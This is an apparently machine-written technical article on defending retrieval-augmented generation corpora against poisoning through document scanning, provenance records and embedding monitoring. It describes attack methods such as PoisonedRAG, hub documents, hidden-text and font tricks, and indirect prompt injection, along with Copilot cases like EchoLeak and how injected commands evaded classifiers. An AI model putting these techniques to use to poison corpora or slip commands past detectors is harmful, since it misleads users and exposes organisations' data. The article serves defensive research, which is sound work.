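# Ingestion controls for retrieval corpora: document scanning, provenance records and monitoring of embedding clusters

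## How documents enter a retrieval corpus and how poisoning works

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system fetches passages relevant to a question from a stored collection of documents, called the retrieval corpus, and gives them to a language model along with the question. Companies use RAG so that an assistant can answer from their own wikis, contracts and email, and search engines use it to summarise web pages. A company that changes its refund policy only has to replace a document, rather than retrain the model.

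Anyone who can add a document to the corpus has some influence over the system's answers. A poisoned document is one that somebody adds to make the system give an answer or take an action of their choosing. They need no access to the model and no contact with the user. The security consultant Schneider (2026) writes in *RAG security* that teams often inspect user input carefully but let documents through unexamined because they count as internal data.

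Ingestion controls are the checks a system runs as it adds a document to the corpus. They include scanning the file and its text, recording where the document came from, and watching for new documents that cluster around one topic. The problems each check can catch depend on how the document reaches the corpus.

### From file to answer

Suppose a support manager saves the company's refund policy to a shared wiki as a PDF. Ingestion, the process that makes the file searchable, has five steps:

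1. A connector loads the file from the wiki.
2. An extractor pulls out the plain text and discards most of the layout.
3. A splitter cuts the text into chunks, the passages that the system will later retrieve as units.
4. An embedding model converts each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers (usually hundreds of them) arranged so that texts with similar meaning lie close together.
5. A database stores the embedding beside the chunk's text.

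A single source can yield millions of pieces of text. For one experiment in *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2025) split the English Wikipedia of December 2018 into 21,015,324 pieces of 100 words.

Now an employee asks how long a customer has to return a laptop. The system embeds the question and compares the result with the stored embeddings, commonly by cosine similarity, which measures how closely two embeddings point in the same direction:

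$$\cos(q,d)=\frac{q\cdot d}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert d\rVert}$$

Here $q$ is the embedding of the question, $d$ is the embedding of a chunk, and the maximum similarity is 1. With toy embeddings of two numbers, a question at (0.8, 0.6) and a refund chunk at (0.6, 0.8) have a similarity of 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96. A parking chunk at (0.6, −0.8) scores 0.48 − 0.48 = 0. The retriever ranks the chunks by this score and takes the top few, often five. The system puts them in the model's prompt, and the model uses them to write its answer.

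That ranking does not depend on whether a chunk is true or who wrote it, so a sentence from a stranger's support ticket is ranked the same way as one from the legal department.

### Who can write to the corpus

A write path is any route by which text can enter the corpus. Most systems have several, and who can use them varies greatly from path to path.

| Write path | Who can usually put text there |
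|---|---|
| Shared wikis and notes | Employees with edit rights, sometimes contractors |
| Support tickets and feedback forms | Any customer, often anyone at all |
| Email and calendar invitations | Anyone who knows an address |
| Shared files and uploads | Members of the organisation, sometimes guests |
| Chat channels | Anyone with an account in the workspace |
| Web crawls | Anyone who can publish a page or edit a public one |

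tianpan.co's *The Attack Vector You Ship With Every Open RAG System* (2026) puts tickets, wiki edits, customer feedback and shared notes on one list, and the point is a fair one: a team that connects its helpdesk to its assistant has given its customers a way to write to the corpus, whether or not anybody thought of it like that.

Far fewer attackers can reach a corpus through chat than through email. In August 2024 researchers disclosed that a message in a public Slack channel could make Slack's AI assistant create a phishing link. According to Schneider, the attacker needed an existing account in the same workspace. Slack patched the flaw on the day it acknowledged it and reported no evidence of unauthorised access to customer data. Noma Security found a flaw in Google's Gemini Enterprise, which it named GeminiJack. Its report, as quoted in Security Affairs' *GeminiJack zero-click flaw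 in Gemini Enterprise allowed corporate data exfiltration*, lists a shared document, a calendar invitation and an email as working entry points.

On the open web, almost nothing controls what can enter a retrieval corpus. In *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI*, the BBC journalist Germain describes spending 20 minutes writing a false article for his own site, which claimed he was the champion hot-dog eater among technology reporters. Within a day, Google's Gemini, its AI Overviews and ChatGPT were repeating the claim, though Anthropic's Claude did not, according to Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026). Public reference works have more editors checking them, but Zou and colleagues cite an earlier, conservative estimate that an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents. They also note that insiders could poison a company's private corpus,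 and login controls do not stop people who already have access.

### The two conditions, and the first measurement

Access alone is not enough for an attacker, because a corpus may hold millions of chunks and the model reads only five of them per question. Zou and colleagues derived two conditions that a poisoned document must meet. The retrieval condition requires its embedding to be close enough to the question's embedding for the retriever to select it. The generation condition requires its text to lead the model to the attacker's answer.

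The experiments show that neither condition is enough on its own. On Natural Questions, a standard question set with a Wikipedia corpus, texts that matched the question but made no false claim filled all five retrieved places, yet the model gave the attacker's answer only 3% of the time. Texts that made the false claim, with no special effort to match the question, took about half of the places and succeeded 69% of the time. The second result should worry defenders, because a false statement on the right topic is already fairly close to the question.

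PoisonedRAG, the attack that met both conditions, became the reference point for the field. Zou and colleagues first posted it in February 2024 and presented it at the USENIX Security conference in August 2025. For each of three datasets they picked 100 questions with short factual answers, had GPT-4 make up a wrong answer to each, and added five poisoned texts per question. The simulated attacker could not read the corpus and could not query either the retriever or the answering model. The measure was the attack success rate, the share of targeted questions that receive the attacker's answer. With Google's PaLM 2 writing the answers, the results were:

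| Dataset | Texts in the clean corpus | Correct answers before the attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 2,681,468 | 70% | 97% |
| HotpotQA | 5,233,329 | 80% | 99% |
| MS-MARCO | 8,841,823 | 83% | 91% |

Five poisoned texts per question succeeded 94% to 100% of the time in the corpus of 21 million Wikipedia passages, depending on the question dataset. The volume of clean text made little difference, which makes sense because poisoned texts only have to rank above the few passages nearest to one question. Keeping the embedding model secret also helped little. On Natural Questions, an attacker with the retriever's parameters succeeded 97% of the time, about as often as one without them.

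Zou and colleagues also put 1,000 other questions to the poisoned system. A poisoned text was retrieved for 0.3% of them, and none of the answers changed. A team that tests its assistant on a general set of sample questions would therefore most likely miss the poisoning.

The high percentages come from favourable conditions. The retriever returned five passages and the attacker had supplied five, so poison could fill the whole context. When the researchers retrieved 50 passages instead, success on HotpotQA fell to 41%. It also fell, to between 52% and 72%, when an agent searched the corpus in several steps. But in *TRIS*, Munir, Ononto and colleagues (2026) re-ran the attack with 50 passages and GPT-3.5-turbo as the answering model. It succeeded 67% of the time on Natural Questions, 87% on HotpotQA and 64% on MS-MARCO. The share of correct answers dropped from 74–82% to 13–33%. The two groups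 used different answering models and built their test corpora differently, so it is hard to say why their HotpotQA figures are so far apart. Retrieving more passages probably helps, but how much is uncertain.

Both groups tested models that are now several generations old, so the exact percentages are a poor guide to an assistant running today. But a better answering model doesn't stop the retrieval half of the attack, because retrieval happens before the model reads anything.

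### Four threats

PoisonedRAG describes an attack that aims several documents at one question. The attacker wants these documents to make up most of the retrieved passages, so they must all lie close to the question in embedding space. This is effective, but it leaves a trace because the documents also lie close to each other.

An attacker may also need only one document to target one question. According to *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), PoisonedRAG is effective only when the poisoned texts outnumber the retrieved texts that contain the correct answer. The original PoisonedRAG experiments are consistent with this. Success was very high when more than three of the five retrieved passages were poisoned, and lower otherwise. But in *One Shot Dominance*, Chang, Li and colleagues report successful attacks with a single poisoned document, and on harder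 questions than earlier attacks could handle. A check that looks for clusters of poisoned documents will not detect this kind of attack, because a single document does not form a cluster.

A hub is a document whose embedding makes it a top result for many unrelated queries, so an attacker who plants one does not need to guess what users will ask. *Adversarial Hubness Detector* (Habler, Narajala and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which one planted hub, built with 100 sample queries, ranked first for more than 21,000 of 25,000 test queries. That corpus contained images, which an attacker can adjust by tiny amounts. The same attack is harder with text because words can't be adjusted as finely.

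In an indirect prompt injection, the document contains a command to the model instead of stating something false, as the documents described so far do. The author may hide the command from human readers in text that only software picks up. Zou and colleagues tested documents with plain instructions to give the wrong answer, which succeeded 62% of the time on Natural Questions and 93% on HotpotQA, in both cases less often than their own method. Besides changing an answer, a command can make an assistant act against its user if the assistant can open links or read a mailbox. However, a text scanner can look for commands, while a fluent paragraph with one wrong fact in it has no such feature to detect.

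### Cases in production assistants

Researchers have shown two of these threats against Microsoft's workplace assistant, Copilot, which answers from a company's email, files and chats.

Zenity Labs' *RAG Poisoning* (3 August 2024) demonstrates the false-fact case. In a staged quarrel between two invented colleagues, one shared a single Word file with the other, under a dull name that suggested a company update. When the second colleague asked Copilot who the next chief executive of Microsoft would be, it gave the name in the file, which was the researcher's own. The victim had not opened the file or accepted the share. Copilot's search index included the file automatically because both accounts belonged to the same organisation's directory, and Zenity Labs warns organisations to consider this before granting guest accounts. Copilot cited the file and showed its author's name, so a suspicious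 reader could have noticed the deception. The demonstration covered only one question and gives no success rate, but it shows that the attack worked on a commercial product with only an ordinary user's permissions.

The other case, EchoLeak, used instructions, which an attacker without an account could send in a single email from outside the company. Aim Labs' *EchoLeak* explains that the chain of flaws could have leaked anything in Copilot's context, including the chat history and any files Copilot had fetched for the user, without the user clicking on anything. Aim Labs contacted Microsoft in January 2025, Microsoft finished the patch in May, and the researchers published in June, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Microsoft confirmed that no customers were affected.

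Microsoft already had a classifier to catch injected instructions, and every reason to build a good one, but the attack email got past it. Reddy and Gujral's *EchoLeak* lists evading the classifier among the steps of the attack. Aim Labs point out that organisations could also have configured Copilot to ignore external email. That setting filters messages by origin, so it does not depend on recognising malicious wording.

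### Measuring a check

Comparing such controls requires three numbers. The false positive rate is the share of harmless documents that a check flags. The false negative rate is the share of poisoned documents that it misses. The attack success rate, as above, is a share of questions instead of documents.

A company might ingest 10,020 documents in a month, of which 10,000 are harmless and 20 are poisoned, with five poisoned documents targeting each of four questions. If a scanner flags 100 of the harmless documents and 18 of the poisoned ones, its false positive rate is 100 / 10,000, or 1%, and its false negative rate is 2 / 20, or 10%.

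Even with those figures, somebody has to review 118 flagged documents, of which only 18, about 15%, are poisoned. In a month with no attack, the scanner still produces about 100 false alarms. Poisoned documents are rare in a normal month, so whether people keep the check switched on depends largely on its false positive rate.

The attack success rate cannot be calculated from the other two figures. If the two missed documents target the same question and together change the model's answer, the attack succeeds on one of the four questions, or 25%. If they target different questions and each is enough on its own to change the answer, the rate is 50%. If the clean passages outweigh them, it is zero. A scanner that misses one document in ten can therefore stop an attack that needs a majority of the retrieved passages, but do much less against one that needs only a single poisoned document.

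Reported attack success rates also depend on how researchers decide whether a reply contains the attacker's answer. Zou and colleagues counted a success whenever the wrong answer appeared anywhere in the model's reply, and then checked by hand. For PaLM 2 on Natural Questions, the success rate was 97% by the first method and 98% by hand. For GPT-4, the rates were 97% and 92%, so differences of a few points between papers may only reflect how replies were scored.

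### Where the controls sit

The three controls apply at different steps of ingestion. Scanning comes first. Software can examine the file as the connector loads it and the text as soon as the extractor produces it, before anything is embedded. The provenance record lists where a document came from, who wrote or changed it, when, and by what path it arrived. It also has to begin at loading, when the connector can identify the account and write path. The record then has to stay attached to every chunk after the splitter divides the document, because otherwise nobody can later tell whether a sentence came from the legal department or a stranger.

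Monitoring of embeddings can only start after the embedding step. It also needs the rest of the corpus for comparison, to establish how close together documents normally are. It needs arrival dates from the provenance record to detect convergence, which is an unusual number of new documents arriving in one small region of embedding space within a short time. Document scanning, provenance records and embedding monitoring can each feed an admission gate, a check that a document must pass before the system can retrieve it. The gate can quarantine a flagged document until someone has reviewed it.

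Schneider recommends further controls at retrieval and generation, on the assumption that some poisoned documents will get through. These later checks have the advantage of running when the question is known, but they also run while a user waits. Munir and colleagues' defence for the retrieval stage adds roughly 16 to 19 seconds per question when its most thorough layer is on. A slow check at ingestion runs once per document, when nobody is waiting for an answer.

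Nevertheless, few papers on defences focus on protecting the corpus from corruption. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) selected 135 works from the literature up to 30 April 2026: 64 mainly on attacks, 56 mainly on defences and 15 on evaluation. Of the attack papers, 42 describe attacks that begin by corrupting the corpus. Only four of the defence papers deal mainly with the corpus's integrity, provenance and remediation. Of the rest, 12 cover defences applied during retrieval, 21 cover defences applied after it, and 19 cover access control and confidentiality.

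The exact ratio deserves some caution because it depends on how papers were selected and classified. A language model did the early screening, then human experts cut 552 eligible works to 132 and added three. Each paper counts only under its main topic, so the four papers exclude retrieval-time methods that could also run at ingestion. Even so, four papers are a small body of research. Two concern provenance, and the other two trace a bad answer back to the passages responsible, after the poisoning has already succeeded.

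## Finding text that people cannot see but software reads

A reviewer sees a document as a page drawn by Word, a browser or a PDF viewer. The extractor instead collects the text stored in the file, which may differ from the text on the page. A reviewer can therefore approve a document without seeing the refund policy that the assistant will quote from it.

Li (2026), in *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models*, compared the text that extractors return from Word, Excel and PowerPoint files with what a reader sees. Li planted unique marker strings in the many places these files can hold text, then ran ten popular extractors on them. Every extractor's output differed from the normal page view in at least one place. In 19 places, at least one extractor returned text that a reader would not see, and in 12, at least one dropped text that a reader would see.

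### How the page and the text come apart

| Class | Example | Ordinary reason for it |
|---|---|---|
| Invisible text | White letters on a white page, text beyond the page edge, a layer switched off | Searchable scans, collapsed web menus |
| Text stored beside the page | Comments, speaker notes, file properties, image descriptions | Editing, presenting, accessibility |
| Deceptive characters | A zero-width character inside a word, a Cyrillic "а" in place of a Latin "a" | Persian and Hindi spelling, multilingual text |
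| Mismatched text layer | The page shows one word and the extractor returns another | Search and screen readers |
| Different value or order | Excel shows $1,000 and the file stores 1,000,000 | Figures in thousands, free slide layouts |

The last column shows the main difficulty for a scanner. In a sample of ordinary files from government and open-data collections, Li found hidden text in 7% of Word documents and speaker notes in 71% of presentations. A company that rejected every Word file with hidden text would reject about 700 harmless files in every 10,000.

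Mismatched text layers are possible because a PDF stores each character as a code that is converted in two separate ways. The font turns the code into a shape on the page, while a table turns it into a letter for searching and copying. An author can also attach replacement text to a passage for screen readers. The PDF standard does not require the table or the replacement text to match the visible page. *What Users See Is Not What Models Read* (Liu and Ming, 2026) gives the example of a page that shows "SAFE" while the extractor returns "FRAUD". A search for hidden text finds nothing on that page because every word is visible. Xiong, Zhu and colleagues, in *Invisible Prompts, Visible Threats*, used altered fonts to hide instructions in web pages.

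Losing text can do as much harm as adding it. One of Li's test files was a pump manual that gave the maximum safe pressure, 80 psi, in the page footer. The extractor skipped the footer, and models given the extracted text answered that the manual did not state a limit.

### How much gets through

Castagnaro, Salviati and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Threat in Plain Text*, tested the loading step of RAG. They built a toolkit of 19 techniques for hiding or distorting text in Word, HTML and PDF files, and tried it on five popular data loaders. The attacks succeeded in 74.4% of 357 scenarios. The researchers also attacked six complete RAG systems, including Google's NotebookLM and OpenAI Assistants, and report high success rates.

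That average combines techniques with very different success rates. OwnYourAI.com's *Enterprise AI Security Analysis*, a vendor's summary of the experiments, reports that tampered fonts and look-alike characters worked every time, while text placed in metadata mostly failed. The metadata result is plausible because some loaders leave metadata out of their output, so text hidden there would go no further.

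Extraction errors also vary by file format. In Li's measurements, PowerPoint extractors mostly added unseen text. Microsoft's markitdown, for example, returned text from nine places that a slide show does not display. Word extractors mostly lost visible text, and the library python-docx dropped six kinds, including headers, footers and text boxes. Six of the seven Excel extractors returned the stored 1,000,000 instead of the displayed $1,000.

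For PDFs, Liu and Ming collected 25 mechanisms that make the extracted text differ from the page. They ran one test file for each through six tools that prepare text for language models:

| PDF tool | Mechanisms that altered its output (of 25) |
|---|---|
| PyPDF | 20 |
| Docling (text mode) | 18 |
| PDFMiner | 17 |
| Unstructured | 17 |
| OpenDataLoader | 11 |
| LlamaParse | 10 |

The low scores make the last two tools look slightly better than they are, because on some files they returned nothing or failed. That protects the model but loses the document. Even so, a team can halve its exposure to these files by replacing one library.

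Changing the model helps much less. Li gave GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 the extracted text of four attack files and asked neutral questions about it. All three gave the attacker's version in all ten trials of every attack. None flagged a total that was a thousand times too large, though the extracted text gave little reason to doubt it because the line items were inflated too. In October 2026, Li tested eight commercial assistants and coding agents, and the attacks succeeded in 64% of 400 trials. Anthropic's chat assistant failed in 80% of its trials, but the company's coding agent, Claude Code, failed in only 24% because it tended to unpack the file and inspect the parts.

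### Cleaning the text

*Hidden-in-Plain-Text* (Guo and Wei, 2026) measured how well simple cleaning works on web content. Its benchmark has 6,200 pages styled like social media posts, with instructions planted in five kinds of carrier. The table gives the share of queries for which the model obeyed a planted instruction. "Sanitised" means software removed hidden elements and risky attributes from the page, and "normalised" means it cleaned up the characters.

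| Carrier | No defence | Sanitised | Normalised | All defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden text elements | 34.0% | 12.3% | 33.1% | 5.0% |
| Text positioned off-screen | 30.1% | 9.8% | 29.3% | 4.6% |
| Image descriptions | 27.8% | 11.1% | 27.0% | 4.8% |
| Screen-reader labels (ARIA) | 9.6% | 9.3% | 9.4% | 5.1% |
| Zero-width characters | 23.2% | 23.0% | 7.8% | 4.2% |

The answering models were fairly small and are now old, so the differences between columns are more useful than the absolute values. The results in the last column are also partly due to a rule that made the model cite a retrieved passage for every sentence, which is applied when the model answers, not at ingestion.

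Before any of this cleaning, the connector can refuse encrypted files that the scanner cannot open and file types for which the team has no tested extractor. This check takes almost no computing power. According to Li, plain text and CSV files leave little room for a mismatch and Office files leave the most, but few companies could run an assistant that ignores Word. A permitted file type also proves little about the content, since Li's attack files were all valid Office documents with no malicious code for a malware scanner to detect.

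The next step is Unicode normalisation. Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, often has several ways to write what looks like the same thing. The usual procedure, NFKC, converts variants such as full-width letters to a standard form, and a separate rule deletes zero-width characters. In Guo and Wei's test, the two together cut the success of zero-width attacks by two thirds and added less than 0.5% to the processing time.

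NFKC does not turn a Cyrillic "а" into a Latin one, so look-alike letters from other alphabets need their own check, such as a flag on words that mix scripts. Normalisation can also damage legitimate text: it turns 10² into 102, and deleting every zero-width character misspells words in Persian. Code samples are also hard to clean because pipelines often preserve them exactly. Deceptive characters in code made up 31% of the attacks that still succeeded after Guo and Wei's defences.

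Stripping metadata and comments removes text that most readers never open. The connector should first copy the author and date fields into the provenance record. How much useful text is lost depends on where people put it. In many slide decks, the speaker notes contain the explanation and the slides only a few headings, so deleting the notes may remove most of what the assistant could have used. Deleting image descriptions causes the same problem, since they may be the only text available for a chart. One compromise is to store notes and descriptions in separate, labelled chunks, which a stricter check can then examine.

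The sanitiser in Guo and Wei's benchmark had little effect on attacks hidden in screen-reader labels, whose success rate fell only from 9.6% to 9.3%. Blind users depend on these labels, so a general-purpose sanitiser has good reasons to keep them. But a retrieval corpus can usually do without the ones that merely name buttons.

The scanner can also check the colour, size, position and visibility settings of text and drop anything a reader could not see. In the benchmark, this cut the success of attacks using hidden and off-screen text by about two thirds. Sanitising added 3.1% to total processing time.

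No list of hiding styles is quite complete, so a filter that relies on one can miss hidden text. Liu and Ming found that OpenDataLoader's filter removed near-zero-size text and switched-off layers but let through white, transparent and off-page text. A rule that is too simple can also delete visible text, such as white text on a blue page. Searchable scans are the worst case, because all their text is in an invisible layer over a picture of the page, and a strict rule would delete it all.

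Sanitising and normalising together reduced the share of questions Guo and Wei's system could answer by about two percentage points and made its search rankings slightly worse. That loss seems acceptable. Guo and Wei then repeated the test on 2,350 real blogs, forums and documentation pages, with attack texts adapted by testers. The attacks' success rate against the sanitised pages rose from 12.0% to 15.8%, compared with 28.9% without a defence.

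### Comparing the page with the text

Instead of listing hiding methods, a scanner can draw the page and check what is visible. Murray (2025), in *PhantomLint*, does this in four steps for each suspicious passage:

1. Find the smallest area of the page that the passage occupies.
2. Render that area as an image.
3. Run optical character recognition (OCR), which reads letters from an image.
4. List the words in the extracted passage that are missing from the OCR result.

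Suppose a supplier uploads a Word report, and the company's extractor reads hidden text but skips footers. Three of the lines below follow Li's test files, and the pump line adds an OCR mistake.

| Part of the report | Extracted text | OCR of the rendered page |
|---|---|---|
| Line 1 | We hold SOC 2 Type II certification. | (nothing) |
| Line 2 | The data transfer was unauthorized. | The data transfer was authorized. |
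| Line 3 | The plant uses a modern pump. | The plant uses a modem pump. |
| Footer | (nothing) | Maximum pressure 80 psi. |

The certification, a claim to have passed a security audit, exists only in the extracted text, so the scanner can drop it or hold the file for review. Murray's comparison would not report the footer, which exists only in the image, because it looks only for extracted words that are missing from the page. Finding lost text also requires looking for words on the page that are missing from the extracted text.

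Lines 2 and 3 are harder. OCR often confuses "rn" with "m", so a practical comparison has to allow small differences. "Modern" and "modem" are two letter edits apart, but so are "unauthorized" and "authorized". A tolerance loose enough to allow the OCR mistake will also allow a change that reverses an audit finding.

Word order causes a similar dilemma. One of Li's slides reads "Contractor indemnifies Client", but several extractors return "Client indemnifies Contractor". Comparing word lists finds no difference because both versions contain the same words. A comparison that also checks order will detect the change, but it will also flag tables and two-column pages, where OCR may read across the page while the extractor reads down each column. Liu and Ming's scanner, which inspects the PDF's structure without rendering it, found ambiguous reading order in about 3% of 4,722 ordinary academic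 papers.

PhantomLint found the hidden text in all 26 of Murray's synthetic test files, and its false positive rate was about 0.092% in an evaluation on 3,402 documents. The rate is low partly because PhantomLint runs OCR only on passages that resemble instructions to a model, so it would never check the false certification claim. Running OCR on every passage would also cover hidden factual claims, but it would produce more false alarms and take much more computing time. In Liu and Ming's tests, rendering and OCR took over 20 seconds per PDF, while their structural scanner took less than 0.3 seconds. At 20 seconds each, 10,000 PDFs would occupy one machine for about 56 hours.

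The structural scanner can flag harmless files. It flagged 6.8% of the academic papers with high confidence for unusual fonts, and all 30 flagged papers that the researchers inspected were harmless. They recommend using such flags to decide which files to render rather than which to block.

Li's defence, Prism, also renders files only when necessary. The Office standard specifies whether a word is hidden, whether a footer appears and how Excel displays a number, so Prism works these out from the file in about half a millisecond. It can detect that "un" is hidden text in front of "authorized" without OCR. Where the layout depends on the viewing program, Prism renders the file with two programs and compares the results, which takes about 12 seconds. Around 21% of Word documents might need this, but 99% of presentations would. Prism recovered the visible content in all 28 additional attack files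 that Li made for its fast component, and flagged 5 of 193 harmless documents (2.6%). Several of those five did contain a real mismatch, such as text left outside the slide.

A company could skip the comparison and index only the OCR text. Liu and Ming consider rendering the strongest defence against mismatched text layers if the system applies it to every file. Google's Gemini web chat resisted all 25 of their mechanisms in documents of up to 80 pages, but 21 of them worked at 120 pages, most likely because the service had switched to text extraction to save money. OCR can also pick up text that people cannot see. Murray's software could read almost-white letters on a white page, so PhantomLint blurs low-contrast areas before running OCR. Indexing OCR text also brings every recognition error into the corpus, including misread figures in tables.

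### False statements in plain sight

None of these measures catches a false statement written in visible text. If somebody edits the wiki to say that customers have 90 days to return a laptop instead of 30, the file type is allowed, the characters are normal, and the rendered page matches the extracted text. The PoisonedRAG experiments used ordinary readable passages of this sort. These measures also miss visible commands, which accounted for 49% of the attacks that survived Guo and Wei's defences. A classifier for injected instructions may recognise some of those commands by their wording.

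## Scanning the text for instructions and machine-made wording

After cleaning, the extracted text should be close to what a human reader sees, so scanners can check its wording. Three kinds of scanner judge each document separately. Trained classifiers and language-model detectors look for commands addressed to the assistant. Perplexity filters look for text to which a language model assigns low probability, because software that searches for word strings to fool a retriever often produces gibberish.

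### What each scanner computes

A trained classifier is a small language model fine-tuned on labelled attacks and harmless text. Meta's PromptGuard, released in 2024, labels a piece of text as benign, injection, or jailbreak (an attempt to talk a model out of its safety rules). Others, such as Prompt-Guard-2 and ProtectAI-v2, return a probability that the text is an attack, and the operator sets the threshold for flagging it. Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, gave these classifiers at most 512 tokens (a few hundred words) at a time. At that limit, an operator would have to split a long contract into pieces.

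The simplest detector built on a language model is a judge. The operator asks a general-purpose model whether the document contains an injection and uses the probability of "yes" as the score. Known-answer detection is less obvious:

1. The detector makes up a random secret string.
2. It tells a language model to repeat the string and ignore the text that follows, which is the document.
3. If the string comes back, the document passes. If it does not, the model has probably obeyed something in the document, and the detector flags it.

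A model that is easily misled by injected instructions is better at detecting them. Liu, Jia and colleagues (2025) therefore fine-tuned their detector, *DataSentinel*, to be more vulnerable, training it against attack texts that they kept adapting to evade detection. In their own tests, it flagged almost no clean text and missed at most 7% of the text contaminated by existing attacks.

A perplexity filter runs a language model over the document and measures how well the model predicts each token (a word or part of one) from those before it:

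$$\text{PPL}(d)=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p(w_i\mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\right)$$

Here $n$ is the number of tokens and $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If the model gives every token a probability of 1 in 10, the perplexity is 10. If it gives every token 1 in 1,000, the perplexity is 1,000. The filter flags documents whose perplexity is above a chosen value.

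### PromptGuard and DataSentinel on six corpora

*CleanBase* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares both detectors with its own method, which looks for groups of similar documents. The tests used six public corpora, with planted documents from nine attacks. The misses in this table are for black-box PoisonedRAG, in which the attacker has no access to the retriever.

| Corpus | Documents | PromptGuard: harmless flagged | PromptGuard: poisoned missed | DataSentinel: harmless flagged | DataSentinel: poisoned missed |
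|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 2,681,468 | 35.9% | 3.8% | 0.7% | 99.2% |
| HotpotQA | 5,233,329 | 57.5% | 0.0% | 0.5% | 94.6% |
| FiQA (finance) | 57,638 | 31.1% | 22.0% | 1.0% | 96.8% |
| ArguAna (arguments) | 8,674 | 6.2% | 99.8% | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| SciFact (science) | 5,183 | 0.3% | 57.2% | 0.1% | 100.0% |
| FEVER (Wikipedia) | 5,416,568 | 36.4% | 30.8% | 0.3% | 100.0% |
| Average | | 27.9% | 35.6% | 0.4% | 98.4% |

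Jin and colleagues tested the original 2024 version of Meta's PromptGuard, counting both its injection and jailbreak labels as flags. It would remove about three million harmless documents from HotpotQA, though its results there otherwise look good. On ArguAna, it flagged 6.2% of the harmless documents and 0.2% of the poisoned ones, so a flag there was, if anything, a sign that a document was safe.

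They also measured how false flags affected retrieval. They took 500 harmless documents that at least one of the three methods had flagged and wrote a question from each. With no defence, the retriever found the source document for 94% of these questions. After PromptGuard removed the documents it had flagged, that fell to 10%. The sample is biased against PromptGuard, which had raised most of the false flags. On ordinary test questions, the share of relevant documents retrieved fell from 54% to 49%.

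DataSentinel has the opposite problem, because it looks for instructions and a plain false statement contains none. The wiki page with the false 90-day return period gives the detection model no instruction to follow, so the model repeats its secret string and the document passes. Liu and colleagues reported that their method works less well when the attacker's task is the same as the user's, as it is here. The user asks for the return period, and the assistant gives the wrong number. Removing everything DataSentinel flagged cut the average success rate of black-box PoisonedRAG from 52.7% to 52.0%.

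This detector did better on documents with explicit commands, but still much worse than in its own paper. It missed 19% of those that combined several known tricks, 31% of those that told the model to disregard earlier instructions, and 70% of those with the plainest commands. The plain commands told the assistant what to say if asked a particular question. The detection model never receives that question, which may be why it kept repeating its string. PromptGuard missed almost none of the explicit commands.

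DataSentinel is also slow. It took 614 minutes to scan FiQA, or roughly 0.6 seconds per document, while PromptGuard took 13 minutes. That is fast enough for a company that adds 10,000 documents a month, since scanning them would take under two hours, but a first scan of Natural Questions would take about 20 days. Jin and colleagues tested only 5,000 harmless documents from each of the three largest corpora.

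### Commands inside ordinary documents

Newer classifiers still miss many commands inside ordinary documents. Biswas tested three classifiers and a judge built on the open model Qwen2.5-7B. He set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then used the same threshold on emails and tables with a command added at the end. Some commands inserted scams or misinformation. Others, which he calls hijacks, sounded innocent but changed the model's task, for example by making it reply in another language.

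| Detector | Scams and misinformation missed | Hijacks missed | Harmless documents flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI-v2 | 65.0% | 69.3% | 39.7% |
| Prompt-Guard-2, 86 million parameters | 21.7% | 69.3% | 14.5% |
| Prompt-Guard-2, 22 million parameters | 90.0% | 96.7% | 2.7% |
| Language-model judge | 46.7% | 80.5% | 0.1% |

The samples were small (60 scams and 150 hijacks), but the weakness on hijacks is consistent. Biswas attributes it to the classifiers' sensitivity to harmful-sounding content rather than to the presence of a command. ProtectAI-v2 gave innocent-sounding commands an average attack probability of 0.52 on their own and 0.07 inside a document. A team that tests its scanner only on standalone commands will therefore overestimate how well it detects commands inside documents.

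The missed attacks also scored very close to zero, so sending borderline scores to a human reviewer would catch few of them. The judge is more promising because it still scored attacks above harmless documents most of the time. It missed attacks because its threshold was in the wrong place, and setting the threshold on the company's own documents, instead of on short prompts, would probably catch some of them.

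A judge is vulnerable to text in the document that addresses it directly. In Biswas's test, such text raised the judge's miss rate from 71% to 81%. The same text made ProtectAI-v2 and the larger Prompt-Guard-2 catch far more of the attacks, so running a judge and a classifier together has some value.

Two other 2026 evaluations give better results. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested detectors on web pages in three text formats, using F1, a score out of 100 that combines the share of attacks caught with the share of flags that are correct. A small trained detector reached 98 on raw HTML and about 93 on the other two formats, with false positive rates between 1.35% and 7.40%. It beat every general-purpose model prompted to do the same job. Although every format contained the whole attack, detection of subtler commands fell by 14 to 16 percentage points when a page arrived as Markdown, a simplified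 text format, compared with 4 points for explicit commands. An ingestion pipeline has both the original page and the extracted text, so it can scan both.

The other evaluation shows that a high score on familiar data may not carry over to new documents. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) describes an open-source scanner that combines several detectors. One detector had a perfect F1 on the developers' synthetic benchmark but scored zero on 50 new business documents, 30 of which contained reworded injections. The combined scanner caught 73% of those 30. Its F1 of 0.815 implies that it also flagged two of the 20 harmless documents, a false positive rate of 10%.

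### Over-defence

Scanners flag some harmless documents that use the vocabulary of attacks, an error that Li and Liu (2024) call over-defence in *InjecGuard*. In one of their examples, a programmer asks whether to ignore a warning in some code, and ProtectAI-v2 classifies the question as an injection, largely because of the word "ignore".

To measure how often classifiers mistake harmless text for attacks, Li and Liu compared word frequencies in attacks and ordinary requests to find words typical of attacks. They then had GPT-4o-mini write NotInject, a set of 339 harmless sentences that each contain one, two or three of these words. Each of the four open-source classifiers they tested got fewer than 60% of the sentences right. In Biswas's tests on the same set, ProtectAI-v2 flagged 46% of the sentences, the two versions of Prompt-Guard-2 flagged 19% and 13%, and the judge flagged 2.9%.

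Some recent guard models do much better. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports no false positives for two of them. For a third, Granite, the false positive rate rose from 1.77% on sentences with one trigger word to 10.62% on sentences with three. A low false positive rate on NotInject means little without a detection rate beside it, since a scanner that never flags anything would score perfectly.

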